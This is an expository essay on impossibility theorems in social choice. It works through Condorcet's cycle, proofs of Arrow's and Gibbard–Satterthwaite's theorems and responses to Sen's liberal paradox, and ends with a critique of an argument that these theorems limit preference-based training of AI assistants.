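# Impossibility theorems in social choice, population ethics and algorithmic fairness compared

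## What an impossibility theorem says

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no rule of a certain kind can meet every requirement on a short list, even though each requirement looks modest by itself. Such theorems are common in social choice theory, the study of how to combine several people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision. They also exist in population ethics, which compares possible populations that differ in size and welfare, and in the study of fairness in statistical risk scores. The quickest introduction to all of them is a small election that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, analysed in 1785.

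### The majority cycle

Three voters must choose among options A, B and C. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C from best to worst. Voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. They compare the options two at a time, and the majority decides each pair.

| Pair | Voters for the first | Voters for the second | Majority prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 and 3 | 2 | A |
| B or C | 1 and 2 | 3 | B |
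| C or A | 2 and 3 | 1 | C |

So the majority puts A above B, B above C, and C above A. The group has no sensible ranking even though each voter does, and whichever option it picks, two of the three voters would prefer some other one. The same thing can happen in larger groups. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a third of the group holds each of the three rankings, so a two-thirds majority supports each preference in the cycle.

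*A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow that started the modern field, opens with this cycle, using disarmament, cold war and hot war as the options. He thought the same pattern could be seen in Congress, which had recently been considering no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. Arrow was describing a community that chooses repeatedly from a changing set of options. On his account, a rational chooser ranks all the options once and then takes the highest-ranked one available, but in a cycle no option ranks highest.

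A group with cyclic preferences can still reach a decision, but the result depends on which options it compares first, even if no voter's preferences change. Suppose the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it first chooses between A and B and between B and C, then A and B advance to a final choice, and A wins. If the first choices are instead A against C and B against C, then C and B advance, and B wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses this contrast to explain what the economist Charles Plott meant by path dependence. In the remaining arrangement, A against B and A against C, A and C advance, and C wins.

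### The basic terms

Each voter has an *ordering* of the options, but the majority does not. An ordering is a relation that is both complete and transitive. The notation $x R y$ means "x is at least as good as y". The relation $R$ is *complete* if, for any two options x and y, $x R y$ or $y R x$ (or both, which is a tie). It is *transitive* if $x R y$ and $y R z$ together imply $x R z$.

The majority's preferences in the table are complete, since every pair has a winner, but they are not transitive. A stricter rule ranks one option above another only when all three voters agree. The voters do not agree about any pair, so this rule leaves every pair unranked. Its result is transitive but not complete. An unranked pair is different from a tie. If two options tie in an ordering, anything better than one of them is also better than the other, but this need not hold if the two are unranked.

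The list of the three voters' rankings is a *profile*: one ordering per person, all over the same options. A rule for combining preferences turns profiles into collective rankings, and its *domain* is the set of profiles it must be able to handle. With ties allowed, one person can order three options in 13 ways, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Without ties the number is 6³ = 216, and only 12 of those give a majority cycle, namely the profile above with its voters shuffled and the same thing running the other way round. (Twelve in 216 is no estimate of how often real electorates cycle, because real preferences do not spread themselves evenly over the possibilities.)

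A profile of this kind contains only *ordinal* information, which is how each person ranks the options. *Cardinal* information also includes how much more each person prefers one option to another. For example, voter 1 might give A, B and C the scores 10, 9 and 0, voter 2 might give them 0, 10 and 9, and voter 3 might give them 9, 8 and 10. These scores fit the three rankings, and B wins because the totals are 19, 27 and 19. If all of voter 3's scores are multiplied by ten, her ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps between her scores stay the same, but the totals become 100, 99 and 109, and C wins.

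Adding up scores therefore assumes *interpersonal comparability*, which means there is a reason to count a point from one person as equal to a point from another. Arrow held that no such comparison is meaningful, and he let his rules use only orderings.

### A theorem in miniature

A *condition* (many writers say *axiom*) is a requirement on a rule, an ordering or a score. Condorcet's example with three voters proves a small impossibility theorem about the following conditions.

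1. The rule handles every profile.
2. The collective ranking of each pair follows the majority.
3. The result is always an ordering.

No rule for three voters and three options meets all of the conditions. A single profile is enough to prove this because the first condition covers every profile, even though majority voting behaves well on most of the others.

Any two of the conditions are compatible, and the proof gives no reason to give up one rather than another. Without the first, we can keep majority voting and exclude the profiles that produce cycles. Without the second, we can award points for first, second and third places, which on this profile produces a three-way tie, which still counts as an ordering. Without the third, we can keep majority voting on every profile and accept cycles.

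This is a weak theorem, since the second condition amounts to naming one particular method, and a supporter of some other method can ignore it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Condorcet and his successors mostly worked this way, studying the properties of particular procedures. Arrow started from the properties and asked which procedures have them. If a rule is any assignment of a collective ordering to each of the 2,197 profiles, there are 13²¹⁹⁷ rules for three people and three options, a number with 2,448 digits, which is too many to inspect one by one.

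Arrow replaced "follow the majority" with conditions that majority voting satisfies but that also allow many other rules. One of them, *unanimity*, requires the collective ranking to put x above y if everyone strictly prefers x to y. One condition is *weaker* than another if it excludes less, and the weaker the conditions a theorem needs, the more rules it covers. This is why theorists work so hard to make their conditions look harmless.

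### What follows from the proof

An impossibility theorem proves that a set of conditions is inconsistent, but the reasons for dropping one condition rather than another have to come from outside the mathematics. Arrow wrote that his conditions are "of course value judgments and could be called into question". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against calling such conditions "axioms", because readers may take the word to mean a more or less indubitable truth, as in logic or geometry.

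People who accept Arrow's proof have drawn different lessons from it. Arrow continued to rule out interpersonal comparisons and demand a collective ordering, although he conceded in a footnote that this demand for collective rationality was open to dispute. He relaxed the domain condition instead, so a society would need to know in advance that its members' values were similar enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two other readings. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem as a proof that populist democracy is impossible. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, concluded that orderings alone provide too little information for satisfactory social choices. The disagreement is about which conditions social choices should meet, which the proof cannot settle.

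Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, also pointed out that anyone who wants to argue for one particular rule has to keep adding conditions until all its rivals are excluded. If we then add a condition that the remaining rule fails, no rule is left. A well-supported rule will therefore always be one condition away from an impossibility, which is a reason not to treat an impossibility theorem as the end of its subject.

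Kenneth May's 1952 theorem concerns choices between two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, May required a rule to accept any combination of votes, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and respond positively when voters switch sides. Only majority rule meets all four requirements. If we also require two thirds of the jurors for a conviction, no rule meets all five, but juries can still reach verdicts. The new requirement conflicts with treating "guilty" and "not guilty" alike, which a legal system that presumes innocence is not meant to do.

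The names of conditions can also mislead. A dictator, in Arrow's sense, is a person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry imagines a three-member committee that votes by majority. One member, Zelig, adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting closest to him. He therefore always has at least one other vote on his side and always wins, which formally makes him a dictator even though he controls nothing. The example depends on a narrow domain, since profiles in which Zelig stands alone never occur. When every profile is admissible, the formal notion is closer to the everyday one. But whether a theorem matters to a given problem depends on what its formulas require in that problem, which a name like "dictatorship" does not reliably indicate.

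### Four results

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn a profile of individual preferences into a collective ordering. If there are at least three options, no such rule can simultaneously work for every profile, respect unanimity, rank each pair by people's preferences over that pair alone, and avoid having a dictator.

Sen's liberal paradox, published in 1970, also concerns turning individual preferences into a collective ranking, but it requires that each person's own preference decide some private matter, such as whether to sleep on their back or belly. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* summarises the paradox as an inconsistency between an unrestricted domain, freedom, and the weak Pareto principle, which is economists' name for unanimity.

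In population ethics, the input is a set of possible populations rather than voters' preferences, with the number of people in each population and how well their lives go. The output is a *population axiology*, a ranking of those populations by how good they are. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems showing that no such ranking can satisfy a handful of conditions that most people would be reluctant to deny.

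The last result is about risk scores, which use data about a person to estimate the probability of some outcome, such as reoffending. A score is calibrated within a group if, for example, 30 percent of the group's members with a score of 30 percent have the outcome. If the outcome is more common in one group than in another and prediction is imperfect, then outside special cases a score cannot both be calibrated within each group and lead to equal error rates in both.

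### Six questions to put to a theorem

An *escape* is a change to the conditions, cases, inputs or outputs after which the impossibility no longer follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry repeats a remark that Arrow's theorem is about trying to do too much with too little information, which suggests attempting less or getting more information. There are more ways to do either than the remark indicates, and an escape from one theorem may not work for another.

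1. Can a weaker condition replace one of the originals and still secure most of what made the original attractive?
2. If the conditions cannot all hold exactly, how large does the violation have to be?
3. Must the rule handle every case, or do the people concerned have preferences of a kind (all of them judging projects by cost, say) that never produces the contradiction?
4. Would richer inputs, such as comparable scores in place of bare rankings, remove the conflict?
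5. May the rule draw lots among the options, or let them take turns, where it now has to settle on one fixed answer?
6. May the ranking leave some pairs of options unranked?

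## Arrow's theorem on combining rankings

Arrow's theorem covers any finite group of people and any fixed list of at least three options, and it allows people to rank options as tied. In the wording that became standard after Arrow revised his conditions in 1963, no rule meets all five of these:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
2. Collective ordering: the result is always complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
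3. Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x strictly above y.
4. Independence (in full, "independence of irrelevant alternatives"): if each person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of x and y is the same in both.
5. No dictator: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking shares for every pair of options and in every profile.

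Arrow wanted an unrestricted domain because he sought a rule that a society could adopt before learning its members' preferences. He accepted that some prior knowledge would justify a narrower domain. If selfish people are dividing a pie, for example, the rule doesn't have to cover preferences for a smaller slice.

Arrow built the second condition into his definition of a rule because he thought a collective ranking should "reflect rational choice-making". The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this transfers a property of individual choice to groups. In the 1963 edition, Arrow justified the condition differently, arguing that a transitive ranking prevents path dependence. He called unanimity "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

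Arrow observed at the start of his 1950 paper that an ideal dictatorship involves only one will, so its choices can be as consistent as any individual's. He excluded dictators because he was asking whether choices that involve many wills can be consistent too, and a rule that copies one person's ranking does not address that question.

Independence is harder to grasp than the other conditions. In Condorcet's profile, the three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Suppose they change these rankings to BAC, CAB and BCA. Voter 1 still prefers A to C and the other two still prefer C to A, so independence requires the collective ranking of A and C to stay the same. Majority voting satisfies this requirement, since C beats A by two votes to one both times. Borda's rule, which awards 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, violates it, because A and C tie at 3 points in the first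 profile but C beats A by 3 points to 2 in the second.

### The proof

A group is *decisive* for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever every member strictly prefers x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. A dictator is a single person who is decisive for every pair. The proof also needs a weaker notion. A group is *almost decisive* for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all its members prefer x to y and everyone outside it prefers y to x. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the first notion to Arrow and the second to Sen.

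Suppose a rule meets the first four conditions. By unanimity, the group containing everyone is decisive for every pair. We can show in two stages that some single person must be decisive too.

**Power over one pair spreads to every pair.** Let G be a group that is almost decisive for A over B. Take any profile in which all the members of G prefer A to C, and move B as follows:

| People | Ranking |
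|---|---|
| Members of G | A, then B, then C |
| Everyone else | B on top, with A and C below it in whatever order they had before |

The domain is unrestricted, so the rule must handle this profile. It puts A above B because G is almost decisive for that pair, and B above C by unanimity, so it puts A above C by transitivity. Nobody's ranking of A and C has changed from the profile we started with, so A is above C there too, by independence. The people outside G could have had any opinion about A and C, so G is decisive for A over C.

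G is also decisive for C over B, by a symmetrical argument. The members of G now rank C first, A second and B third, while everyone else ranks A last and keeps B and C in their old order. The combined ranking puts C above A by unanimity and A above B because G is decisive for A over B, so it puts C above B.

Applying the same two arguments to the new pairs gives G the rest. A over C gives A over B and B over C; C over B gives C over A; and B over C gives B over A. If there are more than three options, the arguments extend to the additional options one at a time.

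**A decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller one.** Divide a decisive group into two parts, H and K, with at least one person in each, and consider this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| H | A, B, C |
| K | B, C, A |
| Everyone else, if there is anyone | C, A, B |

These are the three rankings from Condorcet's cycle. Everyone in H and K prefers B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. Because that ranking is complete, it either puts A above C or ranks C at least as high as A.

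Suppose A is above C in the social ranking. Only H prefers A to C, and everyone else prefers C to A. By independence, A is above C in every profile where people's preferences between A and C are the same as here. H is therefore almost decisive for A over C, and so decisive for every pair. If instead C is at least as good as A in the social ranking, then B is above A by transitivity. Only K prefers B to A, so K is decisive for every pair by the same reasoning.

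We can keep dividing whichever part is decisive until it has one member, who is a dictator. So a rule that meets the first four conditions must fail the fifth.

With three voters, this takes at most two divisions. We first separate voter 1 from voters 2 and 3. If voter 1 is decisive, voter 1 is the dictator. If not, voters 2 and 3 are decisive together, and we can give voter 2 the ranking ABC, voter 3 BCA and voter 1 CAB. The rule must put B above C, since voters 2 and 3 both do. It must then either put A above C, which makes voter 2 a dictator, or put B above A, which makes voter 3 one.

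Majority voting avoids both results because it produces a cycle on this profile. Under majority voting, any two of the three voters are decisive, but no single voter is. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) states the theorem as the claim that a rule meeting the other four conditions must produce a cycle on some profile. For the points method, the proof fails at a different step because the method violates independence. A group that gets its way on a pair in one profile may not get its way in another where people have the same preferences about that pair.

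The proof needs a third option to extend a group's power from one pair of options to another. With only two options, majority voting meets all five conditions. The proof also needs a finite number of people, or dividing the decisive groups might never end. The version in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses the fact that the decisive groups form an ultrafilter, which implies that any two of them overlap in a third decisive group. In a finite population, we can keep taking overlaps until one person remains. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that this can fail with infinitely many people, as Bonifacio notes in *Dictatorial profiles* (2026).

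### What "dictator" means

Several writers have complained that the word "dictator" suggests more than Arrow's definition requires. An Arrovian dictator does not have to give orders, threaten anyone or even know how the rule works. Other people's preferences can still affect the result when the dictator is indifferent between two options.

Uhlmann (2023), in *Is Arrow's Dictator a Drinker?*, compares the definition of a dictator to a puzzle in logic. In any pub that is not empty, there is someone such that, if that person is drinking, everyone is drinking. This is true even if no customer controls the others. If everyone is drinking, the statement holds for any customer. Otherwise, it holds for anyone who is not drinking, because the "if" part is false. Uhlmann argues that Arrow's dictator may likewise match the collective ranking "by chance", with no power over other voters, and concludes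 that the theorem leaves fair ranked voting possible.

He is right that the definition contains no coercion, but his conclusion does not follow, because someone can control the outcome without controlling the voters. The proof shows that one particular person prevails in every profile, even when everyone else wants the opposite. If she changed her mind about x and y, the collective ranking would change with her, and the others could not prevent it by changing their own rankings.

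The complaint is much stronger for a single profile. Aanund Hylland pointed out in 1986 that one person can happen to be on the winning side of every issue in a perfectly democratic process. Zelig, the committee member who copies his neighbour, is a similar case on a narrow domain.

Bonifacio makes the distinction precise for rankings without ties. He calls a profile dictatorial for a rule if the collective ranking is the same as some person's ranking and nobody with a different ranking could change the result by changing theirs alone. Without the second condition, every profile would be dictatorial for a rule that copies voter 1's ranking when voter 2 puts A first and voter 3's otherwise, even though that rule has no dictator. (The rule violates independence, since voter 2's opinion of A can reverse the collective ranking of B and C.) Bonifacio proves that if every profile is dictatorial,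 then a single person is the dictator in all of them. He needs unanimity and independence only to show that every profile must be dictatorial.

### The dispute over independence

Independence is the most controversial of the five conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that surprisingly little has been written to justify it. Arrow first argued for it using the example of a candidate who dies after voters have cast their ballots. He wrote that the choice among the surviving candidates should not depend on what people thought of the dead one.

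This example is a poor illustration of independence because it removes an option without changing anyone's preferences, whereas independence compares two profiles in which people's preferences differ. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one, though Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later disputed this. The two conditions do differ. Suppose a society ranks all the candidates by points and then crosses out the dead one. The survivors keep their order, so the death makes no difference, but the ranking still violates independence because the points depended on where voters had placed the dead candidate.

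Arrow's second argument, from 1963, was that judgments about social welfare should rest on observable behaviour. Ideally we could observe people's preferences among the options available to society, but we cannot observe their preferences among unavailable ones. This is a reason to ignore unavailable options. Independence goes further, because it applies to every pair, even when other options are available. If A, B and C are all available, we may be able to observe people's preferences among all three, but independence still prohibits using preferences about C to rank A and B.

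Gerry Mackie, a political theorist, argued in 2003 that the case for independence shifts between two meanings of "irrelevant". The encyclopedia entry illustrates his point with the 2000 US presidential election. A collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush should presumably not depend on what voters think of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. But independence also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and so was relevant in the ordinary sense. Voters' preferences about him were as observable as any others.

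Mackie's charge defeats the argument from observability, but we still need a reason why opinions of Nader should affect the ranking of Gore and Bush. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, offers one. He describes a person's ranking as a shadow cast by what each option would be like for that person. An observer who cares about people's experiences but has only their rankings should use all the evidence the rankings contain. Suppose one voter ranks Gore first, Nader second and Bush third, while another ranks Nader first, Bush second and Gore third. They disagree about Gore and Bush, but only the first puts somebody between them, which is some evidence that the difference matters more to her. Pearce concludes that a rational observer would violate independence. He blames the condition on logical positivism, the doctrine that only verifiable statements have meaning, because it encouraged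 economists to dismiss strength of preference.

This evidence is weak, as Sen warned in a passage that Pearce quotes. A small gap in someone's preferences can contain many options, and a large gap can contain none. Weak evidence is still better than none for an observer who must make a judgment. It is less suitable for a public voting rule, because whoever draws up the list of options can add or remove some to change how the others rank.

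The economist Ian Little raised a more basic objection in 1952. If tastes change, he wrote, we have "a new world and a new order", and there is no reason for the new ranking to resemble the old one in any particular way. This objection is fair if the aim is only to judge one existing society. Arrow wanted a rule that people could adopt before knowing anyone's preferences, so he wanted some consistency between profiles. But this does not show that it should be the consistency that independence requires.

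Independence at least leaves room for facts other than preferences. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of taking some money from Peter, who is very rich, and giving it to Paul, who is very poor. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. In a second case Peter is the poor one and Paul the rich one, but Paul still favours the transfer and Peter still opposes it. Independence by itself allows a rule to approve the first transfer and reject the second, because they involve different pairs of options.

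Arrow's other conditions remove this freedom. Suppose that Peter and Paul are the only two people and all four situations are among the options. If the rule favors the first transfer despite Peter's objection, Paul is almost decisive for that pair. The first stage of the proof shows that he is then decisive for every pair, including the one in which he is rich and Peter is poor. So the rule cannot favor whoever is worse off, even though no single condition prevents it from depending on who that is.

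### When voters misreport their preferences

Arrow's theorem holds even when all voters are honest. Pearce notes that Arrow explicitly excluded strategic behaviour, and the impossibility would remain if we knew everyone's true preferences. A separate result, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1975, covers strategic voting.

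The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that choose one winner from every profile of rankings without using chance. Such a rule is *manipulable* if, in some profile, a voter can get a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking. By the theorem, if at least three options can win and the rule is not manipulable, one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

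Suppose seven people each vote for one candidate, with ties broken alphabetically. Three vote for Bush, three for Gore and one for Nader, so Bush wins. If the Nader voter prefers Gore to Bush, she does better by voting for Gore, who then wins with four votes. Other methods allow voters to gain by misreporting their preferences in other ways. By the theorem, every method allows this in some form unless it has a dictator or fewer than three possible winners.

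We can derive this from Arrow's theorem by using a rule that is not manipulable to build a collective ranking of the possible winners. To compare x and y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and rank the winner higher.

This ranking satisfies independence, meaning that its comparison of x and y depends only on how voters rank those two options. Suppose one voter could change the winner from x to y by rearranging only the options below them on her ballot. She prefers one of those results, so if her true ranking were the ballot that produces the other, she would gain by lying, which we assumed no voter can do. Similar arguments show that either x or y always wins, that the ranking respects unanimity and that it contains no cycles. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking therefore has a dictator, whose favourite always wins under the original rule.

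The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem can also be proved without Arrow's theorem, by using the method of Arrow's proof directly. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) calls a group of voters decisive if an option wins whenever all the members put it first. It then shows that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group, and repeats this step until a single decisive voter is left.

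The connection between the two theorems provides another defence of independence. The political scientist Iain McLean wrote in 2003, "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability", where "I" stands for independence. This is a better argument than either of Arrow's for elections in which voters can lie. But any election with three possible winners and no dictator is manipulable to some degree, so the argument has to be about how much manipulability there is. It also doesn't support independence in the case Arrow was considering, where everyone's preferences are already known.

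## Sen's liberal paradox, and user choice against welfare in AI assistance

Rejecting independence answers Arrow's theorem but not Sen's 1970 theorem, which does not use independence. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from a common complaint that majority decisions are illiberal. If you prefer pink walls to white ones, society should let you have them, even if most of the community would like your walls white. Sen shows that this problem affects every method that respects unanimity, not just majority voting.

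Sen keeps two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and unanimity, but applies unanimity to choices, so the rule never chooses an option when everyone strictly prefers another available one. His third condition, *minimal liberty*, requires that at least two people are each decisive over a personal pair of options. If such a person prefers either option in her pair to the other, the rule never chooses the other while the preferred one is available.

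No rule can meet all three conditions and still choose an option every time. Requiring a choice is weaker than Arrow's requirement of a collective ordering, since the rule only has to pick an option, not rank the rest. Minimal liberty has to cover two people because if only one person had rights, a rule could respect them and satisfy unanimity by copying her whole ranking.

### The book

Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the novel at the centre of a British obscenity trial in 1960. Two people, whom we can call Prude and Lewd, have these preferences:

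| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude disapproves of the book but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would take even more pleasure in the thought of Prude reading it.

Suppose each man is decisive over whether he reads the book himself or nobody does. Prude prefers that nobody reads it, so his right excludes "Prude reads it". Lewd would rather read it himself, so his right excludes "nobody reads it". Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so unanimity excludes the one remaining option. The resulting ranking is a cycle, with "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".

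The general proof has three cases. If two people are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it. If their pairs share one option, we can give them the preferences of Prude and Lewd. In the third case the pairs share no option, and the first person is decisive over x and y and the second over z and w. Suppose the first ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. Their rights put x above y and z above w. Both also prefer y to z and w to x, so unanimity completes the cycle x, y, z, w, x. We can give everyone else one of these two rankings, because the domain is unrestricted.

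Each case uses a single profile, so it doesn't need the independence condition, which Arrow's proof uses to carry conclusions from one profile to another.

### Limiting unanimity

Prude and Lewd agree that Prude should read the book rather than Lewd, but each prefers this because of what the other would read. Sen concluded that whether a unanimous preference should count depends on the reasons behind it, and in 1976 he proposed a way to limit when such preferences count. Suzumura (2007) reconstructs the proposal in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*.

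In the book example, Prude's and Lewd's preferences within their own protected pairs give a complete ranking, with Lewd reading the book first, nobody reading it second and Prude reading it last. Sen calls a person *liberal* if he asks society to count only those of his preferences that fit a ranking formed this way. A liberal Prude still asks society to count his preference for nobody reading the book over reading it himself. He would also still rather read it than leave it to Lewd, but he no longer asks for that preference to count. No unanimous preference then constrains the social choice, and Lewd reads the book. The result is the same if Lewd is the liberal one.

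One liberal person is enough to avoid the paradox, however meddlesome everybody else is, as long as the rights are *coherent*, meaning that they never conflict with each other. But rights sometimes do conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose whether to paint their own house white or blue. Alice wants the houses to match and Bob wants them to differ. If both are white, Bob prefers to change his to blue. Alice then prefers to change hers to blue, Bob prefers to change his back to white, and Alice prefers to do the same, so both houses are white again. If each is decisive over their own house whatever colour the other one is, their rights alone produce this cycle, and limiting unanimity can't remove it.

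Sen's proposal leads to an outcome that both Prude and Lewd like less than another available one. It also works only if somebody is willing to give way. Suzumura allows for a "passive" liberal, who only wants to be liberal and leaves an informed umpire to work out which of his preferences to drop. But if nobody is willing, the contradiction returns. Sen's complaint was about people's motives, but his formal proposal ignores them. Even if Prude wanted to keep the book from Lewd out of concern for him, a liberal Prude would have to withdraw the same preference.

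### Waiving a right

Allan Gibbard kept unanimity and changed the rights. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes the rights in Gibbard's version as alienable, meaning their holders can give them up.

Prude has a reason to waive his right. If he insists on not reading the book, Lewd can use his own right to read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude would do better to read it himself, so Gibbard treats his right as waived. Lewd keeps his right, because using it saves him from his worst outcome, in which nobody reads the book. Both men prefer that Prude read the book rather than Lewd, and the rule can now follow that preference, so Prude reads it.

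This works as logic but is less convincing as an account of liberty. Once Lewd has promised to leave the book alone, Prude would rather not read it, so someone has to supervise his private reading, which is an odd way to protect his freedom. The rule also infers the waiver from Prude's preferences, though he might refuse such a bargain on principle or not know that it is on offer. Giving up a right is different from having someone else calculate that you would gain by giving it up. If we require actual consent instead, unanimity fails whenever Prude withholds it.

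### Rights outside the collective ranking

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick denied that rights should enter a collective ranking. People exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society chooses among the remaining possibilities. In Sen's example, society has nothing left to choose once Prude has declined the book and Lewd has taken it.

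The economist Michael Farrell made a similar proposal in 1976. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) quotes it at length. Farrell treated options that differ only in somebody's private affairs as socially equivalent. Society chooses between groups of equivalent options, and private decisions determine which option in the chosen group comes about. In the book example, "nobody reads it" is equivalent to each of the other two outcomes, so all three belong to one group and society has no decision to make.

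Both proposals remove the contradiction by no longer applying unanimity to the pair that caused it. Prude and Lewd would still both prefer a different outcome. The proposals are in effect Sen's own answer, except that they don't need a liberal volunteer. They also depend on knowing which matters are private, and Farrell admitted that separating these from public matters would take "value judgements and political disputation".

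Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura used game theory to develop Nozick's idea in 1992. On their account, having a right means being permitted to choose among certain actions, and the outcome depends on what everyone does. The painted houses show why this is attractive. Whatever colours Alice and Bob end up with, one of them would rather have chosen the other colour, given what the neighbour did. If having a right means that your preference is decisive, somebody's right is violated every time. But each of them chose their own paint without interference, so it is hard to see whose right was violated.

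Games do not rescue unanimity, though. Change the preferences so that Alice and Bob each like white best for their own house, whatever the other does, but care even more that the neighbour's house is blue:

| | Bob paints white | Bob paints blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice paints white** | Third best for both | Best for Alice, worst for Bob |
| **Alice paints blue** | Worst for Alice, best for Bob | Second best for both |

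White is the better choice for each neighbour whatever the other does, so both houses end up white, even though both neighbours would prefer two blue houses. Gotoh and colleagues cite proofs from 1996 and 1997 that several natural variants of Sen's paradox return when we describe rights as permitted actions. They add that supporters of this approach were trying to describe rights more accurately and had not claimed that the paradox would go away.

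Sen replied in 1992 that the important question is how a society decides which actions to permit. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker who share a public space. We can write down a game in which the smoker may light up, or one in which the non-smoker may forbid it, but game theory gives no reason to prefer either.

Sen returned to the dispute in his Nobel lecture and separated two aspects of liberty, being in charge of your private choices and getting what you would choose. He granted that social choice theory had concentrated too much on the second, but thought it equally narrow to consider only the first. His solution is to decide how much priority liberty and unanimity should have over each other, taking account of the trade-offs that the people concerned would endorse. This is sensible, but those priorities still have to be worked out.

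Other ways of describing freedom have not removed the problem. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* derives a version of the paradox for Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, which it finds formally very similar to minimal liberty. According to the blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung later proved that the conflict can still occur when people understand and describe the same events differently, which some had hoped would soften it.

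### Mishra's argument about AI training

Developers often train AI assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare the assistant's answers, the developer trains a *reward model* to predict which they prefer, and the assistant learns to give answers that this model scores highly. The people comparing answers may disagree, and Mishra (2023) argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that Arrow's and Sen's theorems therefore limit what this training can achieve.

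Mishra assumes that every rater has an ordering of possible exchanges with the assistant, that the developer combines these orderings with a voting rule and, generously, that the raters are representative of the users. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training an assistant while treating raters equally. Sen's theorem leads Mishra to conclude that democratic training can respect the private ethical preferences of at most one rater, so an assistant trained this way "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build assistants for particular groups instead of one for everybody.

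The first conclusion misdescribes Arrow's theorem, which is about whether any rule meets all the conditions, not whether a rule is unique. Many rules treat raters equally, including Borda's points method, but they violate some other condition. Mishra does give a good example of how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose 30 percent of raters rank three answers 1, 2, 3, 45 percent rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25 percent rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 2 has the most first places, but answer 1 wins a run-off against it by 55 percent to 45. (The paper appears to swap these two winners.) The three rankings are also the ones in Condorcet's cycle, so majority voting on pairs gives no winner.

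Developers may be using a voting rule they never chose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews evidence that the usual training objectives amount to implicit voting rules, most notably Borda's, even when the designers meant to stay neutral. This makes Mishra's demand for disclosure more useful but also harder to meet, because someone first has to work out what the rule is.

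Borda's method, applied to the preferences of Prude and Lewd, gives 3 points to "Prude reads the book", 2 to "nobody reads it" and 1 to "Lewd reads it". A reward model that reproduced these totals would favour giving Prude the book, although he would rather that nobody read it. Borda's method respects unanimity, so Sen's theorem implies that it must override somebody's protected choice in some profile, as it does here.

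Mishra's version of Sen's example does not produce a contradiction. Two raters rank three statements about a political party: (1) the party is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, and (3) its agenda is complicated and fits neither description. Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respect for individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this conflicts with unanimity. But A and B agree only in preferring 3 to 1, and the order 2, 3, 1 respects that. To get a cycle, B would have to rank the statements 1, 2, 3. If A is decisive between 1 and 3 and B between 2 and 3, their rights then put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, while both prefer 1 to 2.

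Changing B's ranking repairs the logic, but these options still don't concern anything private. Whether a party is fascist is not A's personal business or B's, and if everyone gets the same answer, A cannot choose one for herself without also choosing it for B. A protected pair needs options that specify who gets which answer, such as "A gets the neutral answer and B gets the blunt one". An assistant that adapts to its users can offer such options. If users care only about the answers they get, it can give each of them their favourite, and no other arrangement would be better for everyone. Sen's conflict arises only if users care about what other users are told.

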